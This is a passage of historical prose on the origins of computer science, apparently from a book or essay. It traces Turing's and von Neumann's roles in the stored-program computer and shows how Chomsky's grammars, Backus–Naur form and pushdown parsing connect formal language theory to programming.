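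Bullynck (2019), in *Switching the engineer's mind-set to boolean*, found that engineers brought Shannon's result into daily use gradually, although popular histories often credit his thesis with transforming circuit design. Bullynck also found that the result was not an isolated one. At first the algebra helped in only a few situations, and engineers had to combine it with other techniques and their own know-how. It became more generally useful once circuit design had settled into standard situations.

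### What Turing proved in 1936

Turing's paper "On Computable Numbers" showed that no definite method can decide, for every formula of basic logic, whether it can be proved. The German mathematician David Hilbert and his colleagues had asked for such a method. Turing first had to say what a definite method is, and he identified it with what a very simple imaginary machine can do. The machine looks at one square of a paper tape at a time, writes or erases a symbol there, moves one square along, and switches between a finite number of states.

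Turing then proved that no such machine can determine, from the description of an arbitrary machine, whether that machine will ever print a 0. He also showed how to write, for any machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0. A method for deciding whether any given formula is provable would therefore also decide whether any given machine prints a 0, so no such method can exist. The American logician Alonzo Church had just reached the same conclusion in a different way.

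The universal machine, which can imitate any of the others, was a step in this argument. Early readers paid little attention to it. Haigh and Priestley point out in a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM that Church reviewed the paper without mentioning the universal machine. Even the logician Martin Davis, who later made it the centre of his history of computing, told readers of his 1958 textbook they could skip the page on it.

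### From ENIAC to EDVAC

Meanwhile, engineers at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School were building ENIAC for the US Army. It was extremely fast for its time, but about 11,000 of its almost 18,000 vacuum tubes went into a writable memory of only 200 decimal digits, or 55 tubes per digit. Presper Eckert, who led the engineering, estimated that ENIAC's cables, switches and tables held about 7,000 more digits of instructions and data. Storing those at the same rate would have taken another 385,000 tubes.

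Eckert's solution was the mercury delay line, which stores digits as pulses of sound circulating through a tube of mercury. Memory this cheap removed any reason to keep instructions on separate hardware. In a 1946 lecture that Haigh and colleagues quote, he presented ENIAC's successor, EDVAC, as a cure for ENIAC's faults, with "no cords, no plugs, and few switches". The designers also did not have to guess how much room to set aside for instructions and how much for data, because users could divide the shared memory differently for every problem.

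Eckert's partner John Mauchly gave another reason in 1947. The instructions for a long calculation would overflow any memory if written out in full, but most of them repeat a few short sequences. A program could store each sequence once and alter its instructions slightly for each use.

The mathematician John von Neumann joined the discussions about a new computer as a consultant in 1944 and wrote up the plan the following spring in the "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC". Only his name appeared on the title page, and people have argued ever since about how many of the ideas were his. He was surprisingly tentative about the most famous one, storing instructions and data in the same memory. He wrote that the parts of the memory had different functions, but that it was "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ".

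He was much firmer about simplicity. ENIAC had circuits for addition in every one of its accumulators, the units that held its numbers, whereas EDVAC would have one adder and do one thing at a time. Computers on this plan needed far fewer tubes than ENIAC. The EDSAC at Cambridge had about 3,000, the Manchester machine 1,300 and the Pilot ACE, a small version of Turing's design, 800.

The First Draft limited how a program could change itself. One of the 32 bits in each word of memory marked it as a number or an instruction, and a program that wrote to an instruction could change only the address in it. The design had no conditional jump, so to branch, a program had to alter the address in an ordinary jump. In an online exchange about the phrase "stored program" (Haigh, 2012), the historian Brian Randell recalled that Turing's ACE proposal, from later in 1945, did allow operations on stored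 instructions. Randell considered this a necessary last step toward the stored-program computer, so by his definition the First Draft doesn't quite describe one, though it usually gets the credit.

ENIAC makes the term "stored-program computer" even harder to define. In early 1948, a team working with von Neumann converted it to run programs in the new style. It ran them before the Baby, a small Manchester prototype usually called the first stored-program computer, ran its first program on 21 June. But ENIAC kept its instructions in a memory that the program could read but not change.

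### Neurons as circuit diagrams

The First Draft cites only one publication, a 1943 paper on the brain. In it, Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist and neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, described idealised nerve cells that either fire or stay silent at each tick of a clock. Inputs can excite a cell or inhibit it. A cell fires if enough exciting inputs were active at the previous tick and no inhibiting input was. In the form von Neumann used, with a number for each cell's threshold, a single cell can do the basic operations of Boolean algebra:

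| Inputs | Threshold | The cell fires after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, both exciting | 1 | A or B |
| A and B, both exciting | 2 | A and B |
| A exciting, B inhibiting | 1 | A and not B |

A cell can also feed its own output back to itself, and this gives it a memory. Von Neumann used the trick to keep track of the carry in a binary adder. The carry cell has a threshold of 2 and three inputs, namely the two digits to be added and its own last output. To add 3 and 1, which are 011 and 001 in binary, the circuit works from right to left:

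| Digits | Carry from the last step | Active inputs | Does the carry cell fire? | Digit of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | yes | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 | yes | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | no | 1 |

The answer is 100, or 4. Other cells work out the digits of the sum.

Arthur Burks, a logician who had become an engineer on the ENIAC team, remembered von Neumann cheerfully announcing that he could build an adder with five tubes. Eckert told him it would take at least ten. Von Neumann drew his circuit on the blackboard, and the logic was correct, but the engineers explained that one tube would not have the power to drive the next in time. He conceded that an adder needed five tubes for the logic and five for the electronics.

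The neuron notation suited von Neumann because it let him describe what a circuit should do without choosing the tubes. It also influenced his vocabulary, since he called the parts of the computer "organs" and its store a "memory". But Haigh and Priestley think he used the notation only as a convenient way to write down digital logic and did not derive the machine's plan from it. That seems right, since the plan directly addresses Eckert's complaints about ENIAC.

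The same idealised neurons also led to a new branch of theory. In 1951 the American logician Stephen Kleene asked which sequences of inputs a network of them can recognise. His answer appeared in 1956 in *Automata Studies*, a collection edited by Shannon and McCarthy. A network with ten cells has at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states, and its next state depends only on its present state and the next input. Such a device is called a finite automaton. Kleene proved that these networks can recognise exactly the sets of sequences that one can build from single inputs by choosing between alternatives, putting one sequence after another, and repeating a sequence any number of times.

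A finite automaton needs only two states to tell whether the number of 1s it has read so far is odd or even. But no finite automaton can check whether a row of 0s of any length is followed by an equally long row of 1s, because with enough 0s it runs out of states to count them. Woods's parser for LUNAR was an extension of a finite automaton.

### Did EDVAC come from Turing?

In *The Universal Computer*, Davis traced the computer back through three centuries of logic, beginning with Leibniz. According to a review in Times Higher Education, *A digital drama of logical and tragic lives* (2001), he treated Turing's influence as crucial, while earlier accounts gave more weight to von Neumann or to Eckert and Mauchly. Copeland made a stronger claim for Turing in HuffPost's *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing* (2013). The computer scientist Moshe Vardi had called it "simply ahistorical" to say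 that Turing invented the stored-program concept. Copeland agreed that von Neumann wrote the first paper on how to build such a machine electronically, but insisted that "the fundamental conception" was Turing's.

Turing's own writings link his computer, the ACE, to his earlier work in logic. In 1947 he described digital computers as practical versions of his universal machine. In the few surviving pages of a draft of his 1945 design report, he wrote of modifying the arrangement in "Computable numbers" to get a practical form of machine. By then, however, he had read von Neumann's First Draft, and he told readers to consult it alongside his report.

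The evidence that von Neumann took the idea from Turing is weaker. The two men had known each other since 1935. Von Neumann praised the universal machine in a letter of November 1946 and in lectures in 1948 and 1949, all after the First Draft. Stanley Frankel, who had worked with him at Los Alamos, said that von Neumann knew the importance of Turing's paper by 1943 or 1944 and firmly gave Turing the credit. But Frankel wrote this decades later, which makes it weaker evidence than an account from the time.

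Then Priestley found a typescript of three lectures by von Neumann, "High Speed Computing", in the papers of Herman Goldstine, who had worked closely with him on the ENIAC project. In the third lecture, von Neumann first remarks that developing a computing machine "can be considered as a problem in logic", then explains the universal machine clearly and with approval. The typescript shows that he had understood Turing's paper by 1945, which people could only suspect before Priestley's discovery.

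The typescript is undated, which matters because if von Neumann gave the lectures before he wrote the First Draft, he had Turing's machine in mind as he designed EDVAC. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh and Priestley date the lectures to the summer or autumn of 1945, after the First Draft, partly because an adder in the third lecture resembles one that Goldstine sketched for von Neumann in a letter that May. This argument is fairly weak, because von Neumann drew the same adder in pencilled notes, one page of which is dated 2 December 1944, and minutes of a March 1945 meeting record him proposing adders that fit the drawings in those notes. The lectures could be earlier than Haigh and Priestley think, although von Neumann could also have used an older adder in a later lecture.

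Even an early date would not show that von Neumann got the plan of EDVAC from Turing. He used the universal machine to make a point about what machines could compute. He remarked that the comparison with a real computer fails because nobody can wait forever for an answer. He spent more than twice as long on neurons, and the typescript stops before he explains how a real machine would control its own steps.

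The First Draft separates the instructions for a particular problem from a fixed control unit that carries out whatever instructions it receives, as Turing's universal machine does. Those who think Turing influenced the design cite this similarity, but von Neumann had already seen the same separation at Harvard in Howard Aiken's Mark I, which read its instructions from a paper tape. Aiken had begun that project without knowing of Turing's work.

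Haigh and Priestley also stress that von Neumann credited Turing freely in his later theory of automata, but not in his reports on computer design or in his letters and speeches seeking money for computers. In *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* (Communications of the ACM, 2014), Haigh argued that the First Draft would have been no different if Turing had never written his paper, except perhaps in its neuron notation, since McCulloch and Pitts had cited Turing. He also argued that Turing's machine had no internal writable memory and took its instructions from a tape. This is less convincing, because the tape is writable and holds instructions and results together, so in that respect it is closer to EDVAC's memory than to Aiken's tape.

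Haigh and Priestley have the better case on EDVAC. Eckert and Mauchly had engineering reasons for every major feature, and no document shows von Neumann using Turing's paper to choose any of them. But when Haigh and Priestley call Turing machines "irrelevant to people trying to design the first real electronic computers", they overlook that Turing was one of those people. They also accept that a background in logic deeply shaped von Neumann's approach, and his preference for a few general mechanisms over many special ones made his plan simpler than ENIAC. Davis's broad claim about logic is therefore better supported than the narrower claim about Turing's paper.

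Turing's 1936 paper became a foundation of computer science only later. In the early 1950s, universities had no computer science departments, and people who wanted to create them needed theory that did not already belong to engineers or mathematicians. According to Haigh, they took the paper from mathematical logic and used it as a foundation for the new field, and by the end of the decade many of them were using Turing's machine as their model of computation.

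### What people paid for

The US Army paid for ENIAC because it needed firing tables, which gunners used to aim for a given range and conditions. Each table required calculating thousands of trajectories. One trajectory took a person with a desk calculator about 20 hours and ENIAC about 30 seconds. The war ended before ENIAC was ready, and its first big job, in December 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. The Army also paid for EDVAC. Von Neumann had become interested in computers because of his work on explosions, and the machine he later built at Princeton did calculations on weapons and weather.

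In Britain, scientists at Cambridge used EDSAC for research in many subjects, and the National Physical Laboratory wanted the ACE for its new mathematics division. Turing told Ross Ashby that he was more interested in using the ACE to model the brain than in its practical applications, but his employers were not funding it for that purpose.

Commercial computers came next. Simpler machines were cheaper and more reliable, and Eckert and Mauchly had left the university to sell them. In 1951 the US Census Bureau took delivery of their first UNIVAC, and the British catering firm J. Lyons began using its own computer, LEO, to calculate the value of its bakeries' output. Business records contain many words, such as customers' names and addresses, but a computer can sort and print them without any grammar.

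None of these machines was designed to understand language. When Weaver wrote to Wiener about translation in 1947, ENIAC was already running and the plan for EDVAC had been circulating for almost two years.

Codebreaking comes closest to being an exception. The engineer Tommy Flowers designed Colossus to attack German teleprinter messages, and it began operating at Bletchley Park in early 1944. It compared the intercepted text with possible settings of the cipher machine's wheels and counted how often the symbols fitted a certain pattern. The right setting gave a higher count than chance because the symbols in German teleprinter text are not randomly distributed. German has doubled letters, for instance, and operators often pressed the shift and space keys more than once.

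Colossus therefore exploited the statistics of a language, much as Weaver later hoped translation machines would. But it had no dictionary or grammar, and would have worked just as well on any other symbols with the same uneven distribution. It found wheel settings, leaving people at Bletchley who knew German to read the messages. It could not easily have been adapted for translation, because its operators used plugs and switches to set it up for a narrow range of tasks, and it could not do even long multiplication. The government kept it secret until the 1970s, so most computer designers could not learn from it, though Turing and Newman knew what it had done.

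## How the study of language shaped computer science

Human language had almost no part in the design of the first computers, but it may have mattered more to how people programmed them. Hopcroft and Ullman (1969) made the strongest case for this in their graduate textbook, *Formal Languages and Their Relation to Automata*. In their account, the theory of formal languages "sprang to life around 1956", when the linguist Noam Chomsky published a mathematical model of grammar as part of his study of natural languages. Soon afterwards, the programming language ALGOL was defined using one of Chomsky's types of grammar. Programmers then learned to build compilers, which turn a programming language into machine instructions, from such definitions. By 1969, Hopcroft and Ullman thought that no serious study of computer science was complete without the theory.

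According to this account, a linguist trying to describe English gave computer science one of its main tools. The mathematics supports much of this, but the claim about where the tool came from is less certain.

### Chomsky's classes of grammar

In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), Chomsky asked what kind of device could produce all the grammatical sentences of English and nothing else. He ruled out finite automata, which have a fixed number of states. In English, "if" pairs with "then" and "either" pairs with "or", and one pair can sit inside another, as in "If either the train is late or the bus is full, then we walk." Chomsky showed that a device needs at least 2*ᵐ* states to keep track of *m* such dependencies. Ten of them require 1,024 states, and there is no limit on nesting in English grammar, so no finite automaton has enough states. People don't speak in sentences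 with ten such pairs open, and Chomsky admitted that a cap on sentence length would make a finite-state grammar possible, but he thought it would be too complex to be of much use.

Chomsky's next model was a grammar of phrases. Its rules rewrite a sentence as a noun phrase and a verb phrase, then rewrite the verb phrase as a verb and another noun phrase. A few more rules supply the words of "the man took the book". Chomsky compared deriving a sentence this way to proving a theorem, with the starting symbol as the axiom and the grammar's rules as rules of inference.

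Chomsky (1959), in *On certain formal properties of grammars*, arranged grammars in a series by restricting the rules more and more tightly. Each restriction shrinks the range of languages that the grammars can produce. With the numbering and the machines that Hopcroft and Ullman give, the series looks like this:

| Type of grammar | What a rule can do | Machine that recognises the language | Example |
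|---|---|---|---|
| 3, regular | Replace a category with a symbol, or with a symbol and a category | Finite automaton | Strings with an odd number of 1s |
| 2, context-free | Replace a category with any string, wherever the category occurs | Pushdown automaton: a finite automaton with a pile of symbols, of which it can reach only the top one | A row of 0s, then equally many 1s |
| 1, context-sensitive | Replace a string with one at least as long | Linear bounded automaton: a Turing machine that can use only the stretch of tape its input occupies | Equally many *a*s, *b*s and *c*s, in that order |
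| 0, unrestricted | Replace any string with any other | Turing machine | Programs that eventually stop |

A pushdown automaton can check the 0s and 1s by adding a mark to its pile for each 0 and removing one for each 1. If the pile runs out exactly when the input does, the rows are equal. This fails for the *a*s, *b*s and *c*s, because checking the *b*s uses up the marks the machine would need for the *c*s.

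By 1959 Chomsky had matched machines to only the most general and the most restricted classes of grammar in his series. In *Context-Free Grammars and Pushdown Storage* (1962), he published a proof, worked out with the French mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, that pushdown automata accept exactly the context-free languages.

Computer scientists found the context-free class the most useful of the four, but Chomsky thought it inadequate for English. In 1956 he said it worked only for a small set of simple sentences, and he wanted to derive the others from these using further rules called transformations. By 1962 he had "no doubt" that context-free grammars could not describe natural languages, although linguists had no sound proof until 1985, when Stuart Shieber published one for Swiss German.

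### Backus's notation for ALGOL

In May 1958 a committee of Americans and Europeans met in Zurich to design a common language for scientific calculation, soon called ALGOL. Their report described the language with patterns and notes in English. *Notation* (de Beer, 2006) points out that readers could not tell whether a compound statement was allowed to be empty, and that a row of dots had three different meanings in a single pattern.

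John Backus, a member of the committee, had led the team at IBM that created the programming language FORTRAN. Backus (1959), in *The syntax and semantics of the proposed international algebraic language*, warned that people writing compilers from the informal description would each have to make their own decisions, so the same program might behave differently on two machines. He proposed to define legal programs by exact rules. These five are a simplified version of his rules for arithmetic:

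- ⟨exp⟩ :≡ ⟨term⟩ or ⟨exp⟩ + ⟨term⟩
- ⟨term⟩ :≡ ⟨factor⟩ or ⟨term⟩ × ⟨factor⟩
- ⟨factor⟩ :≡ ⟨variable⟩ or ⟨number⟩ or (⟨exp⟩)
- ⟨variable⟩ :≡ a or b or c
- ⟨number⟩ :≡ 1 or 2 or 3

Names in angle brackets stand for categories, ":≡" means "can be", and "or" separates the alternatives. Every other mark stands for itself. Each line of this derivation replaces one category from the line before:

1. ⟨exp⟩
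2. ⟨exp⟩ + ⟨term⟩
3. ⟨term⟩ + ⟨term⟩
4. ⟨factor⟩ + ⟨term⟩
5. ⟨variable⟩ + ⟨term⟩
6. a + ⟨term⟩
7. a + ⟨term⟩ × ⟨factor⟩
8. a + ⟨factor⟩ × ⟨factor⟩
9. a + ⟨number⟩ × ⟨factor⟩
10. a + 2 × ⟨factor⟩
11. a + 2 × ⟨variable⟩
12. a + 2 × b

In "a + 2 × b", the whole of "2 × b" comes from a single ⟨term⟩, so a compiler that follows the grammar multiplies before it adds. The grammar has no rules that would group the string as (a + 2) × b. Backus could choose rules that left only the grouping he wanted, whereas nobody can change English to remove one of the two groupings of "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box".

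The Danish mathematician Peter Naur used the notation in the report on the revised language, ALGOL 60. He replaced ":≡" with "::=" and "or" with "|", and spelled out Backus's abbreviations. The notation is now usually called Backus–Naur form, or BNF. *Backus Normal Form vs. Backus Naur Form* (Morrison, 1993) quotes a fellow committee member, Friedrich Bauer, who thought Naur's changes "not worth mentioning" but accepted that Naur had made the notation widely known.

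Backus's rules did not cover every requirement for a legal program. He had to state in English that no two statements may have the same label, and that every array must have exactly one declaration. Context-free rules cannot enforce such conditions, because they replace a category without regard to the rest of the program. Robert Floyd proved in 1962 that no context-free grammar fits ALGOL 60 exactly. A long variable name has to match its declaration wherever it appears, and checking two later appearances against the declaration is much like checking that the rows of *a*s, *b*s and *c*s are equal in length.

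### Rules as equations

Ginsburg and Rice (1962), in *Two families of languages related to ALGOL*, proved that rules like Backus's define exactly the context-free languages. They treated each rule as an equation between sets of strings. Take the rule

⟨s⟩ :≡ 01 or 0⟨s⟩1

Read as an equation, it requires the set *S* to consist of 01 and every string that one can make by putting a member of *S* between a 0 and a 1. To find such a set, start with nothing and apply the rule again and again:

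- after one round: 01
- after two rounds: 01, 0011
- after three rounds: 01, 0011, 000111

Continuing this process indefinitely gives the smallest set that satisfies the equation, and this set contains exactly the strings the grammar derives. The same method works for any number of rules that refer to one another.

The result let people who studied programming languages and people who studied grammars use each other's theorems, though it is hardly surprising given how alike the notations are. Some mathematicians began to call context-free languages "ALGOL-like", as Ginsburg and Spanier did in *Bounded ALGOL-like languages* (1964).

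### Did Backus get the idea from Chomsky?

Backus's notation is equivalent to Chomsky's grammar, but accounts differ on whether it came from Chomsky. A page from Columbia University calls it an application of Chomsky's grammar. Shasha and Lazere, in *John Backus*, write that Backus applied a formalism Chomsky had just invented, but they also quote him as saying, "I didn't know anything about Chomsky." Backus had sworn that the idea came from the American logician Emil Post, whose work he had encountered in a course that Martin Davis taught at an IBM centre on the Hudson.

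The dates conflict. According to Davis's records, he taught the course in 1960–61, but Backus presented the notation in June 1959. Backus could not explain this. Davis guessed that Richard Goldberg, a logician on the FORTRAN team, had talked to Backus about either Post or Chomsky. In his tribute *John Backus, 1924-2007* (2007), the computer scientist Jim Horning says only that Backus remembered Post from his mathematical education. Horning's version avoids the conflict because it omits the course, which is the detail that can be checked.

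Backus's paper cites neither Chomsky nor Post, and its only reference is to the Zurich committee's report. Its terms "metalinguistic formulae", "variables" and "connectives" do sound like logic, though. *When Technology Became Language* (Nofre, Priestley and Alberts, 2014) compares Backus's approach to the way the philosopher Rudolf Carnap defined formal languages. Backus was wrong about the course, so his memory is weak evidence about Post too, but nobody seems to have produced evidence that he had read Chomsky.

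In the 1920s the logician Emil Post studied proofs as strings of symbols rewritten by fixed rules, without regard to their meaning. Chomsky's grammars are a special case of such rewriting systems, and in a footnote to his 1959 paper he traced his use of the word "generate" to Post. He also built on the practice of linguists, who already divided sentences into phrases and phrases into smaller ones. Chomsky's method therefore came partly from logic, and programmers may have taken it from logic directly.

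### The pushdown store

Research on translation has a more direct claim to some of the methods for using grammars. Ida Rhodes, at the US National Bureau of Standards, devised "predictive analysis" for Russian sentences. Her method keeps a list of what the rest of the sentence should contain and checks each new word against the most recent prediction. Anthony Oettinger's translation group at Harvard developed the method and described the list as a pushdown store, in which the last item to go in is the first to come out. With Chomsky's small grammar, the method works like this:

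| Predictions, most recent first | Next words | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| sentence | | Replaces it with a noun phrase and a verb phrase |
| noun phrase, verb phrase | the man | Removes the noun phrase |
| verb phrase | | Replaces it with a verb and a noun phrase |
| verb, noun phrase | took | Removes the verb |
| noun phrase | the book | Removes the noun phrase |
| (none) | (end) | Accepts the sentence |

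Chomsky acknowledged the connection in 1962, when he wrote that the theory of pushdown automata was the theory of predictive analysis as Rhodes and Oettinger understood it. By 1966 the device was standard in compilers. *The Evolution of Compilers* (Jensen, 1966), an internal IBM paper, covered it along with Polish notation, the logician Jan Łukasiewicz's way of writing formulas without brackets.

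But other people invented the pushdown store for other reasons. Turing's 1945 design for the ACE included operations called BURY and UNBURY, which saved a program's place while it ran a subroutine and then restored it. Bauer and Klaus Samelson, who helped to design ALGOL, applied for a German patent in 1957 on a "cellar" for evaluating formulas. Chomsky took the word "pushdown" from Newell, Shaw and Simon, who created the Logic Theorist. Compiler writers would almost certainly have had the pushdown store even if nobody had tried to parse Russian.

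### Parsing programs and sentences

The first FORTRAN compiler, which IBM released in 1957, had no theory of grammar behind it. Backus later said that parsing expressions had been a big problem and that his team's solution looked "astonishingly clumsy". In simplified form, the compiler replaced every + with ))+((, replaced every × with )×(, and put two brackets at each end. That turns a + 2 × b into

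((a))+((2)×(b))

which groups the multiplication correctly. Peter Sheridan, who had programmed the Georgetown–IBM translation demonstration, was on the FORTRAN team and worked on its treatment of arithmetic. He therefore moved from Russian sentences to formulas, but the trick with the brackets owes nothing to the codes in the translation program.

Parsing English required a more general method, because a sentence may have many structures. Around 1960, John Cocke of IBM found one, which David Hays's translation group at the RAND Corporation used. The method first finds the possible categories of each word, then of each pair of neighbouring words, then of each group of three, and so on. To classify a longer group, it tries every way of dividing the group into two shorter ones that it has already classified. A sentence of 20 words has 1,330 such divisions and one of 40 words has 10,660, so doubling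 the length takes about eight times the work.

That is bearable for a sentence but not for a program with thousands of symbols. In 1965 Donald Knuth described a class of grammars that a parser can follow from left to right without going back, in time proportional to the length of the program. Compiler writers could use his method because they could adjust the programming language to suit the parser, whereas linguists could not change English. Oettinger's group at Harvard found several possible structures for "Time flies like an arrow."

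Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had given up on fully automatic, high-quality translation, published some of the basic theorems about context-free grammars with Micha Perles and Eli Shamir in 1961. They proved that every long enough string in a context-free language contains two pieces that one can repeat together, any number of times, and still have a string in the language. This works because in a long derivation some category must appear inside itself, as ⟨exp⟩ does in (⟨exp⟩). Whatever surrounds the inner copy can then appear again, so (a) leads to ((a)) and (((a))). Repeating two pieces can lengthen at most two rows of letters without mixing them up. Therefore no context-free grammar can produce exactly the strings with a row of *a*s followed by equally long rows of *b*s and *c*s.

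They also proved that no program can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether the two languages share any string. Their proof used a puzzle about matching strings that Post had published in 1946. In the year of the ALPAC report, the translation field's own journal also took up such questions, publishing an article by Lea (1966) that compared the power of different grammars and machines.

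### Four ways to program with symbols

Most early programming notations handled numbers well and words badly. Researchers who wanted to work with words or logical formulas built their own tools:

| Tool | Who made it | Original purpose | Language program that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPL, 1956 | Newell, Shaw and Simon | Proving theorems in logic | BASEBALL |
| COMIT, late 1950s | Victor Yngve's translation group at MIT | Letting linguists write their own translation and grammar programs | Yngve's own research programs |
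| LISP, 1958 | John McCarthy at MIT | Reasoning with facts in logical notation | STUDENT, SIR and SHRDLU |
| SLIP, 1963 | Joseph Weizenbaum | Adding list processing to languages such as FORTRAN | ELIZA |

Only COMIT was designed for work on human language. A COMIT rule gives a pattern to look for in a string and a way to rearrange the pieces. For example, a rule can look for any words, then "not", then any words, and keep only the first and third pieces, which deletes the "not". ELIZA's rules work in much the same way, and Bobrow added pattern matching in the style of COMIT to LISP before he wrote STUDENT. Programmers at Bell Laboratories who found COMIT too limited wrote a successor called SNOBOL, which people used to process all kinds of text.

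LISP influenced later programming far more than COMIT did, and its notation for functions came from Alonzo Church's work in logic. People used LISP to write programs that processed human language, but McCarthy did not create it for that purpose.

### Why people call computer codes languages

Nofre and colleagues traced the history of the phrase "programming language" and found that it came more from practical problems with computers than from linguistics. In the 1940s, engineers who thought of computers as robots or giant brains wrote of "the language the machine can understand". The phrase "machine language" was in use by January 1947 and referred to the code of one particular machine.

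By 1955 roughly 200 computers were in operation, of more than a hundred types, and a program for one type would not run on another. At the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground, three different computers had been working side by side since 1951. Organisations that bought a new model had to rewrite their programs and retrain their staff. In December 1955, a group of firms and an air force base that were expecting the same Remington Rand computer made a "common programming language" one of their priorities. Such a language would not be tied to one machine, so they could use it to exchange programs.

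Another group proposed an intermediate language, UNCOL, to reduce the number of compilers. Six programming languages and ten types of computer would require sixty compilers, one for each combination. With UNCOL, they would require sixteen programs, six to translate into it and ten to translate out of it. The project ended in 1962 because its designers couldn't find a form that suited such different machines.

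Machine translation offered an attractive comparison. In 1954 Margaret Harper, a programmer at Remington Rand, asked why people could not translate one computer code into another if they could translate Russian into English. But her comparison did not show anyone how to do it. Nofre and colleagues give more weight to cost, and to university researchers who wanted to keep commercial manufacturers from controlling how people programmed. They still think historians should look more closely at translation projects, where linguists, logicians and programmers met. They also note that linguists, in turn, borrowed concepts from the study of programming languages in the 1960s.

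### Form spread, but meaning did not

Backus had meant to define both which ALGOL programs are legal and what they do, but he finished only the rules for their form and left their meaning for a later paper. When other people took up the problem, they again turned to logic. In the 1960s Peter Landin described the meaning of ALGOL programs with Church's notation for functions. Christopher Strachey, who had written the love-letter program, worked with the logician Dana Scott on a theory that assigns a mathematical function to each program.

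BASEBALL, STUDENT and SHRDLU were of little use for designing compilers. Their designers had worked out what words meant for baseball results, algebra problems or toy blocks, and compilers don't need those meanings. A grammar is much easier to reuse, because its rules work without any knowledge of the subject. Hopcroft and Ullman wrote that people had hoped a formal grammar of English would let computers "understand" it, but that this goal was mostly unrealised.

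The programming language Prolog is a partial exception. Alain Colmerauer, who had worked on machine translation in Montreal, developed it with colleagues in Marseille in 1972 for a program that answered questions in French. In Prolog, a programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer tries to prove an answer from them. The work on French gave the designers a reason to build Prolog, but they took its method of proof from logic.

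### Courses and prizes

Two lists give a rough idea of what computer scientists considered their subject to be. In Curriculum 68, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) recommended 22 university courses. It has also given the Turing Award, the field's best-known prize, every year since 1966. One way to sort the courses and the first fifteen awards is by main subject:

| Main subject | Courses in Curriculum 68 | Turing Awards, 1966–1980 |
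|---|---|---|
| Numerical calculation | 3 | 2 |
| Circuits and computer design | 4 | 1 |
| Discrete mathematics, automata and computability | 3 | 1 |
| Programming languages, compilers and formal grammars | 3 | 7 |
| Artificial intelligence | 1 | 3 |
| Other programming, data and applications | 8 | 1 |
| Understanding natural language | 0 | 0 |

The seven awards for programming languages include those to Backus in 1977 and to Floyd in 1978, the latter partly for his work on parsing. The study of grammatical form was therefore well recognized, although only one of the 22 courses, "Formal Languages and Syntactic Analysis", was mainly about it. Nobody won for a program that understood English. The awards for artificial intelligence went to Minsky, to McCarthy, and to Newell and Simon together, mostly for more general work.

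Some of these choices are debatable. Knuth's 1974 award was for the analysis of algorithms as well as programming languages, and Richard Hamming's 1968 award was for error-correcting codes as well as numerical methods. Course titles also don't show everything the courses covered. The information retrieval course dealt with natural-language text, and a teacher of artificial intelligence could have spent weeks on STUDENT. A recommended curriculum does not show what universities actually taught, and neither list includes much about payrolls and customer records, which occupied a large share of the world's computers.

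The counts also cannot show where ideas came from. The course on formal languages appears once in the table, under programming languages, but its students would have learned theorems by linguists, logicians and an expert on machine translation who had become disillusioned with the field.
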